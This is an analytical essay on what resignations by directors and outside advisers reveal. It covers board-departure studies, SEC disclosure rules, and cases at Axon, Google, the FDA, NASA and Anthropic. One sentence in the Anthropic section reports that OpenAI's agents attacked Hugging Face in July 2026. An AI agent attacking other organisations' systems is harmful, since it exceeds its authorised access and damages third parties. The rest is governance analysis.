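Expected departures did not predict any of these events. After a surprise departure, the rarest events were about a quarter more likely than usual, but the overall chance of trouble rose only from about 19% to 22%. These figures imply that a surprise departure was roughly 1.2 times as likely when trouble was coming as when it was not, compared with ten times for the invented adviser's resignation. A ratio of 1.2 would raise an estimate of 10% to only about 12%.

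The real ratio may be higher for problems that directors know about, because no director can foresee every fall in the share price. The researchers' measure of surprise departures also inevitably includes people who left for reasons that a statistical model cannot detect.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues also examined 124 directors' deaths to test whether directors left because they expected trouble or whether losing them caused it. Deaths are not a response to expected trouble, so if losing a director caused the trouble, it should have followed the deaths too. They found no significant effect on operating performance or on the combined measure of bad events, so they think the directors who left probably saw the trouble coming. However, they could not rule out that losing a director contributed to extreme falls in the share price. A sample of 124 deaths could also miss a modest effect.

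Investors initially reacted to only part of the warning. Share prices fell by about 0.4% to 0.7% around surprise departures, and the companies' shares continued to underperform over the next year.

Directors who resign publicly seem to send a stronger signal. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, compared 52 press announcements of resignations by 69 outside directors between 1990 and 2003 with 52 quiet departures. In half of the announcements, the directors said they were too busy or gave other personal reasons. The researchers classed the other half as conflicts, although only 12 announcements blamed uncooperative managers and seven gave no reason.

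Share prices fell by 3.1% over the days around the announcement that a director had left in a conflict, and did not change significantly when departing directors said they were busy. The fall was several times larger than after the surprise departures, which directors rarely explained by a disagreement, though the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different companies and periods. The directors who left in conflicts were well placed to know about problems, since about 60% of them sat on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, compared with 43% of the outside directors who stayed. The companies' accounts contained signs that managers might have been inflating profits.

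Public criticism may also have had some effect. In the year after a conflict resignation, 58% of the companies changed their chief executive or other top managers, compared with 33% after a director left because he was busy and 4% after a quiet departure. Dewally and Peck conclude that the criticism put pressure on the remaining directors, but they acknowledge that some directors may have resigned because they saw the changes coming.

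Their evidence that shareholders benefited is weaker. Shares in the conflict companies beat the market by an average of 28% over six months, but this result was only marginally significant and most of the gain had disappeared after a year. Seven of the companies left the stock exchange, two after filing for bankruptcy. The researchers assumed that these shares matched the market in the months without data, which may have hidden some losses.

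### Why resignations are hard to interpret

Many advisers sign confidentiality agreements, and some contracts include a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. An adviser under these terms may be unable to explain why she resigned, so outsiders cannot distinguish her from someone who left for a better job. If every informed adviser in the earlier example also had a 10% chance of leaving for personal reasons, an unexplained resignation would raise the outsiders' estimate to about 24%, instead of the original 53%.

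Outsiders might still learn something when an adviser resigns without giving a reason, if advisers with harmless reasons usually mention them. Dewally and Peck found that share prices fell by an average of 1% when directors resigned without giving a reason. But there were only seven such announcements, and the median fall was close to zero.

The reasons people give for resigning are not always true. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite research finding that directors generally do not state their real reasons for leaving. They also examined 361 departures that did not coincide with other company news. Only two of the surprise departures in this group cited a disagreement with management, and most of the rest came with no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments. A resignation attributed to personal reasons is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

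An adviser may also have selfish reasons to resign publicly. She might want publicity for a book, or fear that her university colleagues will blame her for an unpopular but safe product. In a 2009 survey cited by Fahlenbrach and colleagues, 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to do so said they were worried about their personal liability and reputation. Such worries make a resignation more informative if the adviser expects a real problem to emerge, and less informative if she expects only bad headlines.

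Advisers usually give up less than directors when they leave, because their fees tend to be modest and some serve unpaid. Delaware's Court of Chancery has also suggested, in cases involving the companies Puda Coal and Fuqi, that directors who quit during a crisis may breach their duties to the company. Advisers don't normally owe these duties. They can therefore resign more easily, whether on principle or over a minor annoyance.

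Several resignations at once are hard to dismiss as one person's quarrel with the chief executive. In Dewally and Peck's sample, 43 directors left in the 26 conflict announcements, while each of the 26 "busy" announcements involved only one. But eight resignations are not necessarily eight independent pieces of evidence. If two advisers in the example examined the company's records separately and each decided to leave, the estimate would rise to 92%, but it would remain at 53% if the second left only out of solidarity with the first. It therefore matters to outsiders whether the members saw different evidence or all relied on the same presentation.

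The company can also replace a critic with somebody friendlier. Suppose the new adviser has a 5% chance of resigning if there is a problem and a 3% chance if there is not. If she stays, outsiders should hardly change their estimate of the chance of a problem, but the board will look stable and its members may look as impressive as before. A long period without resignations is reassuring only if the members would have resigned had there been a problem.

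### What US companies must disclose

Listed companies in the United States must disclose some information about directors' departures that outsiders usually don't get when an adviser leaves. The companies describe important events in public reports to the securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 5.02(a) of the SEC's *Form 8-K*, as it stood in December 2023, covers a director who resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement about the company's "operations, policies or practices". A dispute about launching an unsafe product would clearly qualify.

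The company must give the date, the committees on which the director served and a brief description of the disagreement. If the director has written to the company about the circumstances, it must publish the letter. It must also show her its account no later than the day it files the report, and let her say whether she agrees. If she replies, the company must publish her reply within two business days.

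Before August 2004, a company had to report a disagreement only if the departing director asked it to. The current rule is much better for outsiders, because a director no longer has to confront the company publicly to make the disagreement known. The company normally has four business days to file its report.

The rule still depends on somebody admitting to a disagreement, because it applies only if an executive officer knows that one caused the departure. If a director says she is leaving because she is busy, a different paragraph applies, and the company has to disclose only her departure and its date. This may be one reason a dispute was mentioned in so few of the surprise departures in Fahlenbrach and colleagues' sample.

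Item 5.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K covers directors and certain senior officers, but not members of an external advisory board. A listed AI company could lose its whole safety council without having to report it under this item, and a private company generally doesn't file the form at all. OpenAI, for instance, could remove two members from its well-being council's page without saying whether they had resigned.

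The SEC also requires a company to report on Form 8-K, under Item 4.01, when the outside accountant who audits its financial statements resigns, because investors rely on that accountant's independence. The public relies on safety advisers for a similar reason when a company uses their names to promote a product. Until the law covers these advisers, a company could promise them the same treatment by contract, including publication of their letters. Keeping that promise would do the company little harm if the advisers left on good terms.

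### Staying, threatening and leaving

An adviser who resigns warns outsiders but loses her chance to change the company from inside. Which matters more depends heavily on how much time she has. Suppose she has a 10% chance of persuading the company to fix a dangerous product at each of the board's next four meetings. Suppose also that if she resigned publicly, there would be a 25% chance that journalists, investors or regulators would force the company to act. If the launch is two years away, she should stay, because attending all four meetings gives her about a 34% chance of success. But if the product launches after the next meeting, staying gives her only a 10% chance, so she should resign.

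A well-informed adviser gives up more by resigning, because she can catch problems that nobody outside would notice, but she can also give a more useful warning. An adviser whom the company tells nothing, and who has no other influence over its decisions, gives up very little and has a strong case for leaving and saying why.

*The dark side of outside directors*, an early version of work by Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), argues that directors' concern for their own reputations gives them a reason to quit just as a company gets into difficulty and could use their help. The researchers later suggested paying directors in ways that make them lose money if they leave before bad news. This would be a poor solution for safety advisers, because a large reward for staying could keep an adviser silent when the public most needs to hear from her.

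A threat to resign can sometimes achieve the same result without losing the critic. In the earlier release example, the company that would bear only 2 of the 5 units of harm preferred release to delay after an alarm, but by just 0.06 units. If it would lose 1 unit through bad publicity from an adviser's public resignation, a 10% chance that she would carry out her threat is enough to make delay the better choice. Deterring a company that expected to bear none of the harm would take a much stronger threat, because that company would avoid losing a full unit by releasing the model without delay.

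The adviser can threaten to resign over the alarm only if she knows about it. She also can't use the threat often. If the company goes ahead anyway and she stays, managers will take her next threat less seriously, and if she resigns, she can't threaten them again. When a private threat works, the public never learns how close the company came to releasing the model.

An adviser can make her threat to resign more credible by publicly announcing, when she joins, what would make her leave. She might say that she will resign if the company releases a major model without showing her the safety tests. Managers then know what would make her resign, and breaking her promise would embarrass her. If she does resign, outsiders can infer the reason even if a confidentiality agreement prevents her from discussing the details.

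## What changed after advisers resigned?

On 6 June 2022, nine members of the ethics board at Axon, the police-equipment maker, resigned over a plan to put drones armed with Tasers in schools. Axon paused the project the same day. Advisers rarely get results so quickly. But the board came to an end, and Axon later returned to armed drones and face recognition, both of which its advisers had opposed.

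Several people have publicly given up on an organisation they had tried to influence, and the Axon case is the best documented. In each case it helps to ask what they knew, what they said, which decision changed within a year, and what happened to the body they left.

### What Axon promised its board

Axon, which was called Taser until 2017, makes electric-shock weapons and body cameras for police. It set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise on, but not approve, products that use AI. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs.

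At its first meeting, the board agreed on operating principles worded as commitments by the company. Axon would let the members discuss the pros and cons of any new AI or police technology that carried substantial ethical risks, and would consult them before launching it. The company would also explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them. As of June 2019, the members had received all the information they had asked for.

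Axon's board members had some trouble using the information they received. Staff spent so much of the early meetings presenting products that members had little time to talk to each other, and on one occasion members learned about a product only shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance, often as short videos, and scheduled meetings around its product development. Employees with ethical concerns could also contact a board member, Tracy Ann Kosa, without going through their managers.

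The members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They had to keep a product secret while Axon was developing it and if Axon dropped it, but could discuss it freely once Axon made it public. These agreements were one reason some civil-rights advocates were reluctant to join.

Axon chose the first members, then added others the board had suggested. Some members refused their fees or gave the money to charity, so the pay probably gave Axon little leverage over them. The company also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, towards the cost of running the board and preparing its report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

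On paper, Axon's advisers had better information rights than OpenAI's well-being council. But the principles provided no remedy if Axon broke them, so members could only complain or leave.

### The face recognition pledge

The board's first report concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. The software made more mistakes with women than with men, and with people of colour than with white people. A false match could lead police to stop or arrest the wrong person. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match faces against a database. Axon agreed the same day, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board* (2019).

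This was the board's best-known success, but Axon did not give up much. It had already told the members that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product. Body cameras also lacked the battery life to scan faces throughout an officer's shift. When Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted the advice, he cited technological limitations as well as ethics, and promised only that Axon would not sell such products on its cameras "at this time", as Complex reported.

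The board may have had more influence on a new tool for collecting data from social media. The nine members who resigned wrote that Axon had withdrawn the software, and they counted this among the board's achievements. Withdrawing an existing tool is a bigger concession than promising not to build one, but the members did not describe how Axon reached the decision.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told its board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the review that followed, which lasted more than a year. A subcommittee did research, consulted Axon's staff and drafted recommendations for the full board.

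The members examined only the use they found most persuasive. Tasers have a range of at most 25 feet, so an officer facing an armed person may use a gun instead. A flying Taser might save that person's life without endangering the officer. The board designed a trial in which a human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones, and police would publish a report each time they used one.

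In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against Axon running the trial, even if it adopted every safeguard. The minority pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities.

The majority doubted that police would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers who lose their jobs for misconduct often find work at another agency. The board had also asked whether Tasers lead police to use more force overall, and Axon paid for a review of the research. Only three of the studies provided much evidence about cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, the use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and the use of guns did not fall. The use of force declined after Axon changed its training.

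Almost all of this evidence was public. The majority based its case on how American police behave, which its members knew from their own careers and from published studies. Axon had to tell them that it was considering an armed drone, but they could advise against one without seeing secret test results. This supports the view that domain knowledge is often enough when advisers are asked whether a company should build something at all.

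### The announcement

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced that Axon was developing drones with Tasers to stop mass shootings. Axon suggested hiding the drones in school ceilings, where a remote operator could launch them using a network of cameras.

The board had briefly discussed school shootings but had never evaluated this use. Its members thought the plan was impractical because many mass shooters wear body armour, which can stop a Taser's probes. They had also warned Axon for years against constant surveillance. Smith had publicly promoted the idea since at least 2019, when he described it in a book (Fortune, 2022).

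Axon told the members about the announcement shortly before making it, but gave them no real chance to discuss the plan. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman says he "begged" Smith not to go ahead without consulting them.

Axon's first operating principle applied whenever the company was considering a technology with serious ethical risks, which plainly includes a weapon in a school ceiling. Axon could therefore offer only a weak defence by arguing that it had promised to consult the board before launching a product, and that Smith had announced only an idea.

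Four days later, nine members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known their role was advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time they objected to the surveillance, the rush, and Axon's failure to consult them as promised, and said they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

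The nine knew a lot about ION and about how Axon made decisions, but probably little more about the school plan than the public did. Their resignation was therefore good evidence that the consultation had failed, but weaker evidence that Axon was hiding a technical danger. The public also learned from it that most of the board had opposed even a much more cautious version of the drone.

Once Smith had publicly announced the armed drone, confidentiality agreements no longer prevented the members who resigned from discussing it. Friedman and his co-authors could publish a long account of their deliberations in January 2023 because they left out product information that Axon had not disclosed. If Axon had quietly continued its work, the members could have resigned but might have been unable to name the product that made them leave.

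### How many members were there?

Sources disagree about the size of Axon's ethics board. Schuett and colleagues write that nine of 11 members resigned, while Friedman and his co-authors say nine of 12. Henriquez's *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (2022) and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) both give a total of 13 members.

Twelve is the most reliable figure, because it comes from people who served on the board and matches the eight-to-four vote. The board had 11 members in 2019, so Schuett and colleagues may have relied on an older list. The total of 13 may include someone who had already left or did not vote, but neither article explains it.

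Nine members resigned, but only eight of the twelve had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who left must have voted for it. That person had supported letting police test an armed drone under strict rules, but resigned because Axon had bypassed the board.

### What happened to the drones

Smith paused the project on the day the nine resigned. He said he had meant the announcement to "initiate a conversation", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The board's private pleas had failed only days earlier, so the pause is unusually good evidence that a public resignation achieved something advice could not.

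Axon faced pressure from critics on social media as well as from the resignations. EFF (2022), a digital-rights group, thanked those critics, and one of its lawyers, Jennifer Lynch, was among the nine advisers who resigned. Pausing was also fairly easy for Axon, because it had no drone to sell and did not expect a working prototype until the following year.

The pause was temporary. By January 2023, Smith was speaking to teachers and policymakers to make armed drones more acceptable. That April, Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons in the longer term. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

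Axon had not shipped any Taser drones by September 2023, but a spokesman told The Markup that the company was still exploring the concept and that interest was highest in uses that could save the lives of police and the public. Axon argued that the drones would save lives, and estimated that police could have used one instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it examined. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The four board members who supported the trial had also hoped to save lives, so Axon's continued interest is not unreasonable in itself. But the estimate does not show whether officers would use a drone instead of a gun, which was one of the board's main questions.

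Some shareholders tried to stop the work. The Jubitz Family Foundation proposed that Axon discontinue the drones, and complained that Smith had ignored the ethics board, a community advisory group and the company's own vice president for community impact. Investors, unlike advisers, can put a question to a vote, though Axon opposed the proposal.

By October 2026, Axon's product description included drones and robotics but did not mention a Taser-carrying drone. The resignations delayed Axon's plan and may have moved its attention away from schools, but they did not persuade the company that arming drones was wrong.

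### The successor council

The ethics board disbanded soon after the resignations. The Policing Project also stopped running the board's meetings, according to its *Axon AI Ethics Board*. By September 2023, Axon appeared to have removed the board's reports and recommendations from its website. The page that had contained them led instead to Smith's letter about pausing the drones.

Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. Its members are academics and community leaders, and they advise on "a limited number of products per year".

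| | Ethics board | Successor council |
|---|---|---|
| Who led it | An outside law professor | An Axon executive vice president |
| Scope | Any AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks | A limited number of products a year |
| Published rules | Operating principles | None on Axon's website in September 2023 |
| Public reports | Several | None on Axon's website in September 2023 |

Axon calls the new council independent, but a company executive leads it, so members would have to criticise the company in front of one of its managers. They may still give frank and useful advice in private, but outsiders cannot tell. Axon refused to let The Markup interview the members or to say whether they were advising on the armed drones.

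The nine members who resigned could not stop Axon from replacing them with a weaker body. One of them, the law professor Ryan Calo, concluded that companies' ethics work needs law as a "backstop". His former colleagues had told governments in 2019 that companies could not entirely regulate themselves.

### Face recognition returns

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that the cameras checked faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people, and that a former chair of the ethics board was among those who raised concerns. The police described the test as a limited trial of the technology's "feasibility and functionality" (Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025)).

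Axon's 2019 promise lasted about six and a half years, half of them after the board had gone. The company did not necessarily break it, because Smith had ruled out face recognition only for the time being, and the technology had improved since 2019. It is fairer to judge Axon by whether the trial met the conditions the board had set.

The board had wanted software that worked equally well for different groups. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that Corsight supplied the algorithm. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using its software after an initial assessment indicated possible demographic bias, though the British Standards Institution gave the company a mark of trust after an independent assessment. In Edmonton, officers trained in face recognition checked possible matches, which should reduce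 the harm from errors.

The board had also wanted a public, democratic decision before any city adopted the technology. Edmonton's police commission reviewed the trial in September 2025 and did not object, but it expected a report from the police before they took the technology further. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that she had not approved the trial. The police replied that they had to send her an assessment but did not need her permission. The trial had some public oversight, but much less than the board had recommended.

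In October 2026, Axon (2026) announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announcement does not mention face recognition. It cites Axon's "independent" advisory council as a key part of responsible innovation, but does not describe anything the council recommended or mention that an earlier board had resigned.

### Google's council of one week

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council ended before it gave any advice. Google announced the eight members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. Four days later Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew. He wrote on Twitter that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for his work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI.

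Meanwhile, Google employees were protesting against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 of them signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people, immigrants and climate change. Google dissolved the council on 4 April and said it was "going back to the drawing board".

Acquisti had not attended a meeting, so he had no inside knowledge of Google's products to reveal. His departure added to the embarrassment, but the petition was probably more important, since Google depends on its engineers much more than on one unpaid adviser. The employees who signed it opposed James's appointment, and by dissolving the whole council Google avoided deciding whether to remove her.

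The dispute was about who should advise Google, and outsiders could follow it by reading the list of members. It provides almost no evidence about whether Google was hiding a dangerous system. It also did not change any known product decision, because the council had not considered one. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but it did not create a similar public council in the following year.

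### The advisers who left over aducanumab

The three advisers who left the FDA in June 2021 knew far more about the decision they opposed. Biogen had tested aducanumab, its Alzheimer's drug, in two large trials, which gave conflicting results. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the more favourable trial was good evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voting members said no, and the other was uncertain.

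The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 for a different reason. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Here the measure was amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brain, which aducanumab removed. But at the November meeting, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence that patients benefited.

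Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned within days. Knopman had not taken part in the November vote because he had worked on one of the drug's trials. Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

The FDA advisers' complaint resembles that of Axon's board, because both groups had carefully studied one question before the organisation acted on another. Axon's members had considered drones in police stand-offs when Smith announced drones in schools. The FDA relied on the drug's effect on plaques, although its advisers had considered whether patients improved. Good access to documents did not prevent this, because the documents concerned the question the advisers had been asked. Advisers also need a right to see the final proposal if it differs from the one they reviewed.

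The FDA kept its approval in place, but in July 2021 it narrowed the recommended use to patients with mild disease, and its acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation of the agency's contacts with Biogen. In April 2022 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials. The drug failed commercially as a result, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling it.

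It is hard to say how much of this the resignations caused. They made the disagreement front-page news, but the drug's initial price of $56,000 a year would have worried Medicare officials anyway, and many other doctors had criticised the evidence. Critics also had their best argument, the committee's public vote, before anyone resigned.

The advisory committee continued. The FDA granted accelerated approval to lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug, in January 2023 without consulting the committee, but did consult it that June before granting full approval. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to require companies to begin a follow-up trial before their drugs receive accelerated approval. Aducanumab was one of the cases that made this reform attractive, though Congress was also concerned more broadly about companies being slow to finish such trials.

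### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after a fire killed three astronauts during a test of Apollo 1. The panel's experts could visit NASA's sites, question its staff and report on what they found. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told Congress that he was more concerned about the space shuttle's safety than he had ever been. He blamed tight budgets and delayed improvements.

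The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The New York Times reported soon afterwards that NASA had earlier removed five of the panel's nine members, along with two consultants. Some of those removed suspected the agency of trying to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it had wanted to bring in people with newer skills.

All nine members serving in September 2003 resigned, a month after the accident investigators published their report. The investigators and members of Congress had criticised the panel as ineffective, and the resignations gave NASA a chance to start again with new people. The members were not protesting against a decision NASA was about to take, and their resignations could not warn of the danger because the disaster had already exposed it.

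The resignations from NASA's safety panel were followed by the clearest lasting reform in any of these cases. NASA appointed new members under a revised charter within months. A 2005 law required the panel to examine the agency's safety culture and to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA, so the panel's influence no longer depended only on the officials whose work it reviewed.

The deaths of seven astronauts explain these changes much better than the nine resignations do. The panel was also established by law, so NASA could not let it disappear. Axon had no legal obligation to keep its board, so when the board collapsed, the company could choose what replaced it.

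### Jacob Coxon's exit from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, an employee rather than an adviser, resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying. Under the signalling model, this sacrifice makes it more believable that he meant what he said.

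As an employee, Coxon could probably see more of Anthropic's work than any outside adviser. But his warning was about the technology as a whole, and people with no inside information have reached the same conclusion. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what a well-placed researcher believed than of a specific problem Anthropic was hiding.

Coxon's resignation attracted wide attention, partly because of its timing. Within days, Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace its development of AI, Sam Altman agreed, and Anthropic pledged to admit outside evaluators.

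There is no public evidence that Coxon changed the company's policy. Amodei's proposals covered international cooperation as well as evaluators, and he is unlikely to have developed them in a few days. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic had experienced its own security incidents, which gave both chief executives stronger reasons to act. Coxon may have made the subject more urgent, or he may have left when his employer's leaders were already moving towards his position.

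His exit also had a different effect from the resignations at Axon, where nine of the twelve advisory board members left, destroying the board and forcing the company to explain itself. A large company can lose one researcher and continue as before, so an employee who leaves alone depends more on journalists and politicians to take up the warning.

### Publicity, reversals and reforms

All five cases received news coverage, so coverage is a poor measure of whether a resignation worked. Fewer were followed by changes within a year, and most of the lasting reforms had other causes.

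| Case | Publicity | Decision reversed within a year | Lasting reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, 2022 | Wide, and focused on the drones | Project paused the same day, then resumed as research | None known; a less independent council replaced the board |
| Google, 2019 | Wide, but about membership | Council dissolved; no known change to a product | None known |
| FDA, 2021 | Wide, and focused on the evidence | No; the FDA narrowed the drug's recommended use | Stricter rules on follow-up trials, with several causes |
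| NASA, 2003 | Much less than the accident itself | None | New panel and reports to Congress, mainly because of the accident |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Wide, alongside chief executives' calls for a slowdown | None traced to Coxon by early December 2026 | Too early to judge |
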